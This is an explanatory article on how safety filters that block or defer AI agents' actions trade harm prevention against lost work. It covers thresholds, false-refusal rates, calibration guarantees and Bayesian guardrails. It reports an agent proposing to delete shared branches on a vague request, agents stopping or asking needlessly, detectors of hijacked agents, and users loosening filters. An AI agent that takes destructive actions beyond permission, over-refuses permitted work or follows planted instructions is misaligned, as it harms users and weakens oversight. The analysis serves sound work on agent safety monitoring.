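# The usefulness cost of safety filters that make AI agents abstain or defer to humans

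## What an abstaining safety filter does and what it costs

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A safety filter checks each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. In the simplest design, the filter estimates the probability that the action will do harm and blocks it when the estimate exceeds a fixed harm threshold. A lower threshold prevents more harm, but it also stops more harmless work and leaves more decisions to people. The filter's usefulness cost is the work that users lose, wait for or have to take over as a result.

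Such filters are in everyday use, mostly in coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 2026, a classifier would by default approve or block actions in the user's place in new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

### One action on its way through

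Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The filter lets the agent read files without a check, because a fixed list exempts tools that change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them afterwards. A deletion on a shared server goes to the classifier, a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. The software removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.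 If it flags the command, it reasons through the same material in a slower second pass. Here it blocks the command, because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone. The agent receives the reason and can try something safer, such as asking which branches the user meant.

Harm in this setting depends on permission as much as on the command. If the user had named those branches on the server, deleting them would have been harmless.

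This design uses no numbers, but the instruction to lean towards blocking acts as a low harm threshold. Other filters do produce a score, and a threshold of, say, 5% can be taken literally only if the filter is well calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty of the actions it scores at 5% would do harm. A badly calibrated filter can still be useful if it ranks riskier actions above safer ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) made this point about image classifiers that decline their least certain cases.

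Situations unlike those the agent or its filter learned from can badly distort the filter's scores. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors meant to catch agents that have begun to follow an attacker's planted instructions. One detector wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new, it wrongly flagged 66% at the same threshold.

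### Ways of not acting

Abstention is any form of not acting. It is called deferral when the decision passes to a human. Some forms reduce an agent's usefulness much more than others.

When an agent refuses at the outset, it does none of the task, but it also leaves nothing half done, and the user can go elsewhere straight away. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an agent that abstains should at least name the missing condition, which would tell the user what to fix.

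An agent that stops partway through a task can leave the user worse off than if it had never started. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models a flight-booking task, and seven cancelled the reservation before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which leaves the traveller with no flight. Some agents halt silently. *AGENTABSTAIN* does not count that as abstention, because the user gets no signal to act on.

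A good question is only a small burden on the user. In an example from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" has to ask which Sarah, how much and why. The user has to send one reply, and the task waits for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort half a million turns of Claude Code by the reason the agent stopped. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35%, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic concedes that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment, in which case they interrupt the user without improving safety.

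Deferral takes the most human attention, because someone has to work out what the agent was doing before making a decision. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to report what it attempted, what blocked it, and what the person now has to decide. In the theory of asking for help, this person is called the mentor, a supervisor the agent can ask for an action. Researchers who study learning to defer train a system to choose between its own answer and a particular human's.

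Many blocks never reach a person, though. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless action (a false refusal), the agent usually retries once and finds another route. The user is brought in only after repeated blocks. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for the Codex feature, describes a similar rule. After a denial, the agent must take a materially safer path or stop and ask, and the user can approve a retry of that one action.

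### Why checking the request is not enough

An agent's errors change things outside the conversation, whereas a user can read a chatbot's bad answer and discard it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, typically an email to a customer, but one such action can limit every later correction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that uncertainty compounds, because an agent that makes an unchecked assumption at the second step bases its third and fourth steps on it.

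The reason to stop may also be missing from the request. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should not. In 97 pairs (37%), the reason against acting, such as a failed tool or two records that disagree, appears only after the agent starts work. They chose that share when they designed the tests, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in an office. Because the reason can appear partway through a task, a filter has to judge actions one at a time. A long task then gives the filter hundreds of chances to err, nearly all of them on harmless actions.

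### Four outcomes, and why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The filter falsely refuses 1% of the harmless actions and misses 10% of the harmful ones, letting them through.

| | Filter allows | Filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** (9,990) | Work goes ahead: about 9,890 | False refusal: about 100 |
| **Harmful action** (10) | Miss: 1 | Harm prevented: 9 |

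The filter classifies 99% of harmless actions and 90% of harmful ones correctly, but only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms (8%) are right. Harmless actions are so much more common that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the harmful actions it catches.

Abbasi and colleagues give the general rule. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions the filter catches and f the share of harmless actions it blocks, then

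share of alarms that are right = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

By the same formula, reducing false refusals raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching more harmful actions does. Cutting false refusals from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share from 8% to 47%, while catching all ten harmful actions would raise it only to 9%. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go rogue, shows the same effect in two monitors at a harm rate of 8.1%. The first caught 95% of rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones, so about 60% of its alarms were correct. The second caught 86% of rogue cases but wrongly flagged 78% of harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms were correct.

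Published test results tend to hide the effect because researchers use test sets with a large share of harmful cases. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested its detector on runs of which 87% were failures, and nearly all of the alarms were correct. By the paper's own calculation, 25% of the same detector's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

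The share of alarms that are false depends on the kind of harmless work an agent does, as well as the amount. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested ranks a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. At that attack rate, 12% of its alarms would be correct if the harmless sessions were all plainly innocent, but only 4% would be if they all resembled attacks. An office whose routine work resembles an attack, such as deleting records in bulk every night, should therefore expect a larger share of false alarms than average.

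*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee an agent's unethical action before it happens, accounts for this rarity in its scoring by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. It requires a monitor to miss at most 25% of the bad cases while at least 70% of its alarms are correct. None of the models it evaluated met both requirements, even though an 8% rate makes them easier to meet than the 0.1% rate in the table would.

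Whether a filter with 92% false alarms is a bad one depends on who handles the alarms. If the agent only has to retry once after each false refusal, a hundred retries in 10,000 actions are a small burden for preventing nine harms. But if a person has to review every alarm, they read eleven harmless cases for each harmful one.

### Counting what is lost

Selective classification, the theory of predictors that may decline to predict, has two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system acts. Selective risk is the rate of errors, or here of harm, among those cases. In the example above, coverage is 98.9% and selective risk is one harm in about 9,900 actions, compared with one in 1,000 without the filter. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, in which nobody receives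 a warning because the system accepted the case.

Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how much coverage is lost for each gain in safety. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network sorted small photographs into ten classes and got about 6.5% of them wrong when it had to answer every time. It answered 96% of the time when its error rate was limited to at most 5%, and 79% of the time when the limit was 1%.

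For agents, coverage depends on which actions are counted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, an enclosed area where the agent may work freely, and 720 needed permission to go beyond it. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Coverage was 99.93% counting all actions, and 99.0% counting only those the filter judged.

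Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 requests, whereas Auto-review interrupted the user three times. A user who approved every request would have let through seven more actions than the reviewing model did, so manual approval scores better if only completed actions are counted.

Other measures can conflict in the same way. Suppose two filters catch the same harms in a batch of 10,000 actions from 500 tasks. Filter A blocks 100 harmless actions and tells the agent why. Each block delays the agent by half a minute, and in ten cases the agent has no other way to do the task, so the task fails. Filter B blocks 40 harmless actions and refers each to a person, who approves them all. Each decision takes the person three minutes, but the reply takes an hour because the person has other work.

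| Measure | Filter A | Filter B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, counting harmless blocks only | 99.0% | 99.6% | B |
| Tasks finished | 490 of 500 | 500 of 500 | B |
| Total delay | 50 minutes | 40 hours | A |
| Human time | None | 2 hours | A |

A company that runs agents overnight would probably choose A, and one that needs every task finished would probably choose B. Coverage also doesn't account for which action the filter blocked. Blocking the email that delivers a finished report can waste the whole task, while blocking ten optional steps may waste nothing.

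Counting finished tasks also fails to distinguish abstaining from causing harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. It helps to score agents both on doing the tasks they should and on holding back from those they shouldn't, but a single combined score can still hide a large difference. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each handled both versions of a task correctly in about 59% of pairs. But Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and held back on 65.4% of those it should have left alone, while Opus completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%.

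These figures exclude users who give up on the filter. OpenAI reports that people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy, so it let the automatic code reviewer it trained for Codex catch somewhat fewer problems. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any Python program outside the sandbox without asking for approval.

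## How the best harm threshold is set, for one action and for long tasks

The best harm threshold depends on the value of an action if it goes well, the damage if it goes badly, and what is lost by holding back. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input it is unsure about. An agent that may abstain from an action faces the same choice.

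### The threshold for one action

Suppose an action brings a benefit b if it is harmless and a loss L if it does harm, and abstaining costs c, for example in the user's wasted time. If the probability of harm is p, acting is worth (1 − p) × b − p × L on average, while abstaining is worth −c. The agent should therefore act only if

p < (b + c) / (b + L)

The numerator is what the user loses when the agent abstains from a harmless action. The denominator is the difference in value between a harmless outcome and a harmful one.

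If a reliable human can finish the task at cost h, the user still gets the benefit when the agent defers. Deferral is then worth b − h, and the agent should act only if

p < h / (b + L)

Suppose an action has a benefit of 1, harm causes a loss of 999, and abstaining or calling a human each carries a penalty of 0.2. If the only alternative is to drop the task, the agent should act when the probability of harm is below 0.0012. If a person could finish the task instead, the agent should act only when that probability is below 0.0002. The best threshold is therefore stricter when a person can finish the task at a small penalty, and more decisions go to people. The calculation assumes that the person is always right and always available, which real reviewers are not.

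The limit should vary by action, because a single threshold will be too strict on valuable actions and too lax on dangerous ones. For example, sending the email that delivers a finished report might be worth 10. With the other figures unchanged, the agent could then accept a harm probability of up to about 0.01 before dropping the task.

Companies seldom put a figure on L. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the example of assigning a loss to an autopilot's decision to disengage. A company can instead cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's: act when the risk is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. Cases exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random. Choosing a threshold therefore implies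 a value for L, even if nobody meant to set one. If acting safely gains 1 and abstaining loses 0.2, a threshold of 5% is right only if harm loses 23. That might be reasonable for a messy edit to a draft, but it is far too low for a leak of customer records.

Chow's rule needs the true probability of harm, but a filter has only an estimate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so a filter with a threshold of 0.0012 can confuse 0.00001 with 0.0005 and still decide correctly. Errors that cross the threshold change the decision, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data. If a filter overstates the risk of bulk deletions and understates the risk of emails, for instance, a separate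 threshold for each would work better than a shared one.

Understating risk can also hurt the user more per mistake than overstating it. If the filter in the example understates risk tenfold, it will allow some actions with a true harm probability of almost 0.012, each of which leaves the user about 10.8 worse off on average than abstaining would. If it overstates risk tenfold, it will block actions with a true harm probability as low as 0.00012, and each block leaves the user at most about 1.1 worse off on average than allowing the action would. A designer who doubts the estimates therefore has a reason to set the threshold below the formula's answer, unless actions in the wrongly blocked range are much more common than those in the wrongly allowed range, as they may well be.

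### How much evidence a low threshold needs

Suppose a filter has let through n test actions and none did harm. The highest harm rate r compatible with this record at 95% confidence solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A hundred harm-free trials therefore show only that the harm rate is probably below 3%.

The table applies the rule to the thresholds above, again with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2 for abstaining or deferring to a human.

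| Loss from harm | Limit if the task is dropped | Harm-free trials needed | Limit if a person can finish | Harm-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.02 | 150 |
| 999 | 0.0012 | 2,500 | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
| 999,999 | 0.0000012 | 2.5 million | 0.0000002 | 15 million |

A company could collect 2,500 trials in an afternoon. It might collect 2.5 million from a widely used product, but only if someone checks each one for harm. If a single trial caused harm, the number required would rise from 2.5 million to about 4 million.

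Even these numbers are too favorable to the filter, because they measure the average harm rate of the tested actions, while the threshold applies to the riskiest action the filter would still allow. A filter can pass millions of trials because nearly all of them are routine file edits, even if the few actions that score just under the threshold are much more dangerous than their scores indicate. To check the threshold, testers need trials of actions that score close to it, and such actions are rare.

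Reducing the loss is often easier than proving that the probability of harm is tiny. If a backup cuts the loss from a deletion, L, from 999,999 to 999, the limit on the probability rises from 0.0000012 to 0.0012, and the number of trials needed to show that the probability is below the limit falls from 2.5 million to 2,500.

### What a stricter threshold buys

Chow also found how much coverage a system loses when its threshold is tightened at each point on the risk-coverage curve. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies the result in quantum physics, explains that when errors are plotted against rejections, the steepness of the curve equals the threshold. This is because slightly tightening a threshold t blocks only additional actions that would have done harm with probability t.

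At a threshold of 0.01, the filter has to block another 100 actions to prevent one more harm. At 0.0012 it has to block about 830, and at 0.0002 it has to block 5,000, nearly all of them harmless. Because each further reduction in the threshold blocks more actions per harm prevented, Chow's rule sets the threshold at the point where preventing one more harm is no longer worth the additional blocks.

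El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the end of the curve where the system must never err. A system can meet this requirement by refusing every case, but they showed that it can sometimes answer many cases and still never err. Suppose the correct answers follow one rule from a known, finite list, without exceptions. The system keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Its answers are never wrong because the true rule is always among those remaining.

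With m training examples, the system's coverage is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

1 − (0.69 × number of rules + ln(1/δ)) / m

For 1,000 possible rules and 10,000 examples, coverage is 93% at 95% confidence. With 100,000 examples, it is 99.3%. El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often.

The result does not hold when the list of rules is infinite. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's counterexample, the cases lie on two curved arcs and the true rule is a straight line between them. All the lines that fit the examples agree inside the polygon formed by the examples on each arc. But the arc bulges out of the polygon, so practically every new case falls outside it and the system abstains, however many examples it has. The two also proved that useful coverage is still guaranteed for easier distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves.

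Agents also don't meet the other condition, that a perfect rule exists. Two users can type the same vague request to delete old branches and mean different things, so no rule that sees only the request and the command can be right every time. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv dropped this condition. Their strategy matches the best rule in the class on the cases it accepts, and it rejects fewer cases as the data grow. But if the best available rule misses 5% of harms, a filter that matches it is still not safe enough for a high-stakes task.

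### Guarantees from test data

Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate at or below a chosen target, rather than requiring zero errors. Their method uses a trained classifier, a set of labelled cases and the exact binomial calculation behind the rule of three to search for the loosest confidence threshold that meets the target. In their experiments, the guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of failing.

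They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. A network called ResNet-50 could answer 95% of the time with an error limit of 7%, 59% of the time with a limit of 2%, and 38% of the time with a limit of 1%. These figures are old, since the networks date from the mid-2010s, but they show how a stricter limit reduces the number of answers. Lowering it from 2% to 1% made ResNet-50 abstain on about another fifth of all the photographs.

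Conformal risk control is a newer and more flexible method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n labelled calibration cases and a loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For a filter, the loss might be 1 if a harmful action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. The method picks the loosest threshold at which

(number of calibration cases in which harm goes ahead + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

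where α is the permitted rate, or risk budget. With 999 cases and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions. The extra 1 in the formula treats the next, unknown case as if it would go wrong.

The result holds for any model and any distribution of cases, even if the scores are not calibrated. But it limits the risk only on average over possible calibration sets. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to find growths in images of the gut, they allowed the system to miss 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the 10% limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is stronger in this respect, because it limits the chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds the allowed risk.

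Very small budgets still need a lot of data. Even if none of the n calibration cases involves harm, the formula cannot give a value below 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 0.0000012 takes about 833,000 cases. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. One of its experiments used 1,075 calibration cases, too few to support a budget below about 0.09%.

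The CORA formula also limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed, which is slightly different from selective risk. If the filter executes only half of the proposals, a 1% budget allows up to 2% of the executed actions to be harmful. CORA describes a 1% budget as a limit on the harmful share of autonomous actions, which is roughly true only when the filter lets nearly everything through.

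Selective risk is harder to control with this method because a stricter threshold can increase it. If the extra blocks all fall on harmless actions, the same harms make up a larger share of what remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their basic method can miss its target by almost any amount when more caution can increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these losses, provided that adding or removing one calibration case barely changes the chosen threshold. A stricter filter can also increase harm in agent tasks, for example by letting an agent cancel a flight but then blocking the new booking.

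All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires both to be independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the next case were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical settings may violate even this. New tools break exchangeability, and so does an attacker who studies the filter. Abbasi and colleagues' detector raised far more false alarms once they hid the tool names, which shows how badly a fixed threshold can perform when the cases change.

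Feng and colleagues partly correct for such changes by giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that are common in actual use. This helps when the mix of apps changes, but not when an app is missing from the calibration set, because it has no cases to weight.

The threshold can also be set during use. The system in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) abstains on everything at first and releases answers only after it has certified a threshold from its running record. A checker grades every answer, including those the system withholds. That is possible for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but nobody can observe what a blocked deletion would have done. An agent's designer would need simulations or human judgements instead, and both are least reliable in novel situations.

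### A stricter threshold or a better estimate

A designer can lower the risk by setting a stricter threshold, but this reduces coverage. A better harm estimate can lower the risk at the same coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments contain a clean example. They ranked the same network's answers on ImageNet by two different confidence scores. When the network answered 60% of the time, its error rate was 10% with the better score and more than 20% with the worse one. (Here only the network's single best guess counted.)

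Comparisons at different coverage can easily mislead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The cautious model may have no better judgement, because the other might also reach 99% if it answered only its surest 5%. They therefore compare systems at the same coverage, and split the remaining errors exactly:

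risk = (errors without abstention − errors fixed − errors withheld) / cases answered

"Errors fixed" counts wrong answers that become right, minus right answers that become wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the filter fixes no errors and withholds nine harmful actions, so the calculation is (10 − 0 − 9) / 9,891, or about one harm in 9,900 actions. An agent that proposed fewer harmful actions would reduce the risk without any extra blocks.

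Zhang and colleagues used this split to examine TruthRL, a method that trains language models to abstain. The original model would have answered 84% of the questions on which TruthRL's models abstained incorrectly. When a simple filter made the original model abstain based on the probability it gave to its own words, that figure was 59%. A filter with a stronger confidence estimate also reached 84%, and the rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers. Training a model for accuracy and then adding a separate filter lowered risk by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with TruthRL at the same coverage, and kept the threshold adjustable.

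A model can abstain at the right overall rate and still abstain on the wrong problems. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide, before trying a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of a small model chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79% of its decisions were right. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised this to 88%.

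Training a model to make better estimates can weaken its other abilities. When Yang and colleagues trained models simply to output the right label, the models kept on average only about a third of their ability to solve the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning avoided that loss. A separate filter cannot damage the agent this way, but someone has to run and maintain it.

### How errors add up over a long task

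A false refusal rate that looks low for one action can be high for a whole task. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a task of 100 harmless actions has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of running without a block, and a task of 200 has a 13% chance. Feng and colleagues report needless interventions at a rate of 0.42% on ordinary phone tasks. If that rate applied independently to each action, 66% of 100-action tasks would run without a needless intervention.

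Risk also adds up over a long task. If each of 200 actions had an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm would be 87%. To keep the total risk at 1% even if every action is at the limit, the designer has to divide 1% by 200, for a limit of 0.005% per action. This limit is safe whether or not the risks are independent, because the chance of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the individual chances.

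The two effects compound, since a longer task needs a stricter limit and also gives the filter more chances to block harmless work. How much they compound depends on how the scores of harmless actions are spread. For example, suppose the share of harmless actions that score above a limit t is the square root of 0.000001/t. A limit of 0.01 then blocks 1% of harmless actions, and a limit of 0.00005 blocks 14%. Over 200 actions, the stricter limit raises the expected number of false refusals from 2 to 28, and practically no task would finish without a block.

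*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting the share of harmful actions can fail to prevent harm in long tasks. If one action in a 200-action task is harmful, the share is only 0.5%, but the harm has still happened. The study replayed 984 recorded runs from each of two agents on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. A filter calibrated on the harm rate per action kept that rate within its budget. Yet at three of the four settings reported, harm occurred in as many runs as with no filter (13.3% in two of them and 22.5% in the third).

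Yu and colleagues treat each whole run as one calibration case. They record the harms that occur before the filter stops the agent, and choose the threshold so that the share of runs with any harm stays within a set limit. In their tests, the share stayed within the limit on average, but when the limit was strict, the filter stopped almost every run, especially for one of the two agents. The record includes only harm done by executed actions, so harm from leaving a task half finished isn't counted.

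Some harms come from a series of actions that can each look innocent. For example, an agent may read a private certificate, copy a detail into a note and later email the note to an outsider. *DreamGuard* (2026), a filter for such cases, keeps a running summary of the task. It can allow an action, block it, or hold it for a closer check when risk has built up.

Yu and colleagues calculated how much harmless work a filter must block when it lacks this history. Suppose one in five emails of a certain kind leaks private data, and the filter cannot tell these from the harmless ones. To keep leaks to 2% of all such emails, it can let through at most one in ten, so it must block at least 90% of the harmless ones. The filter can avoid this if it has information about where the emails' contents came from, but not by changing its threshold. In tests built for this purpose, their filter blocked every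 leak and no harmless work when it looked only at the earlier steps connected to the proposed action.

### Why the worst case overstates the cost

A limit of 0.00005 assumes that all 200 actions are as risky as the filter permits, but most accepted actions score far below the limit. In the illustrative model, half of them score below about 0.000004, and with a limit of 0.01 the average score of the accepted actions is 0.0001. If the scores are accurate, the expected number of harms in 200 such actions is 0.02, so the chance of any harm is at most 2%, far below 87%.

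A designer who wants an average total of 1% could therefore set the limit at 0.0025. In the same model, that limit blocks 2% of harmless actions, compared with 14% under the worst-case limit. Similarly, Franc and colleagues prove that the best threshold for a single case is never lower than the cap on the average risk and is usually higher.

An average risk of 1% per task still allows some tasks to be much riskier than others. A running risk budget fixes this by giving each task an allowance of 1% and subtracting the score of each action that goes ahead. Two hundred typical actions at 0.000004 each would use less than a tenth of the allowance. The agent could then also take a few actions with a risk of 0.001 each, which a fixed limit of 0.00005 would forbid. The budget still needs a cap on single actions. In the illustrative model, allowing every action that scores up to 0.01 would use about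 2% over 200 actions on average. That is twice the allowance, so many tasks would run out before the end, and the filter would then block nearly everything. With a cap of 0.001, average use would fall to about 0.6% and few tasks would run out, while the filter would block about 3% of harmless actions. The agent also needs to plan, because if it uses the allowance on optional steps, it may have nothing left for the email that delivers the result.

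These savings depend on the lowest scores being right. By the rule of three, supporting a score of 0.000004 takes about 750,000 harm-free trials. If actions with that score actually carried a risk of 0.00005, two hundred of them would use up the whole allowance while the filter recorded almost no risk. The worst-case limit doesn't need such precise scores, but the filter must still recognise which actions have a risk above 0.00005.

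Errors are also correlated, which changes how many tasks run without a false refusal. Suppose all the false refusals fall in the 5% of tasks that involve bulk deletions, where the filter wrongly blocks 20% of actions. The overall rate is still 1%, but 95% of tasks run without a false refusal, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. The users who do the deletions get all the false refusals and may well give up on the filter. Correlated misses likewise concentrate harm in fewer tasks, and a filter that misses a danger once is likely to miss it again on a retry.

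Finally, a block doesn't have to end a task. If the agent finds another route after 90% of false refusals, a 1% false-refusal rate ends only about one in ten tasks of 100 actions. But retrying weakens the guarantees. Yu and colleagues calibrated their filter by replaying recorded runs up to the first block. An agent that tries something else after a block enters situations that those recordings don't contain, so the designer has to collect new runs in which the agent and filter interact.

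### When to stop partway

Chow's rule covers a single choice between acting and abstaining. In a long task the agent faces that choice at every step, and the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this for language models that write long chains of reasoning. They assign a fixed value to giving up, which stands for what a human or a stronger model could do instead. The model should stop as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below that value.

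A limit on how often a system may abstain applies to all its tasks together, but the system has to decide whether to abstain at one point in one task, without knowing how much of the limit it will need later. Assigning a penalty to abstention lets it make each decision separately.

Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from a model's internal state, the chance that its final answer would be right. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, one model was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, its accuracy on the rest rose to 64% with their abstention rule and to 34% with the baseline methods. Another model's accuracy rose from 43% to 91% with their rule and to 75% with the best baseline. Estimates made while the model worked were better than estimates made from the question alone, which improved the whole trade-off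 between abstention and accuracy.

The simple rule can stop too early. Suppose success is worth 1, giving up is worth 0.5, and the reasoning has a 45% chance of success, but the next step will show whether that chance is really 90% or zero, which are equally likely. Stopping now, as the rule requires, is worth 0.5. Taking one more step, then giving up only if the chance turns out to be zero, is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues call this gain of 0.2 the option value of waiting.

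For an agent, the extra step is often a harmless check. Suppose a deletion has a harm probability of 0.002, above the limit of 0.0012 from the first example. Deleting immediately is worth −1 on average, and abstaining is worth −0.2. The agent could first list the files, which reduces the value by 0.01. Nine times out of ten, it finds that the risk is 0.0001, and otherwise that it is 0.0191. If it deletes in the first case and abstains in the second, the average value is 0.78. A filter allows this if it blocks the initial deletion, permits the listing, and reassesses the deletion when the agent proposes it again.

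A reasoning model can abandon a chain of reasoning at any point and leave the world as it was, so Davidov and colleagues can give stopping the same value throughout. For an agent, that value can change with each action. If an agent stops after cancelling a flight but before booking a new one, the user is left without a flight. Suppose that finishing the change is worth 1, stopping before the cancellation is worth −0.2, and stopping after it is worth −10. The agent should cancel only if the chance of getting stuck before the new booking is below 1.2/11, or about 11%.

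Changing the trip is still worthwhile if the filter falsely refuses the booking 1% of the time. At a false refusal rate of 14%, as under the strict limit in the illustrative model, an agent with no way around a block should not cancel the flight.

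## Guardrails that assume the worst plausible theory

Guarantees from test data hold only when new cases resemble the tested ones, so they do not cover novel situations. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a safety filter, called a guardrail, that does not rely on this resemblance. The guardrail keeps a list of theories about how the world works and gives each one a probability. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action too high a chance of harm.

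They explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong when the person with the correct theory is in the minority. Obeying the most worried member is always safe, because the true risk cannot exceed the highest estimate on the committee, but it lets anyone with a far-fetched fear veto an action. The guardrail therefore uses the highest risk estimate from only those theories that are still plausible given the evidence.

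Each theory starts with a prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives each theory's posterior probability.

### One deletion, three theories

Take the agent that wants to delete old branches, and suppose the guardrail has three theories about them.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the deletion does harm |
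|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the branches | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| A colleague sometimes uses them | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| A live service depends on them | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.006. Most of it (0.005) comes from the live-service theory.

A parameter called α, between 0 and 1, determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if

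its probability ≥ α × (its own probability + the probabilities of all theories ranked above it)

The top theory always passes. The colleague theory passes if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and the live-service theory passes if α is at most 0.01. The cautious bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory that passes. The guardrail compares this bound with its harm threshold, which is 0.02 here.

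| α | Theories that pass | Cautious bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nobody uses them | 0.0001 | Allow |
| 0.05 | Nobody, colleague | 0.01 | Allow |
| 0.005 | All three | 0.5 | Block |

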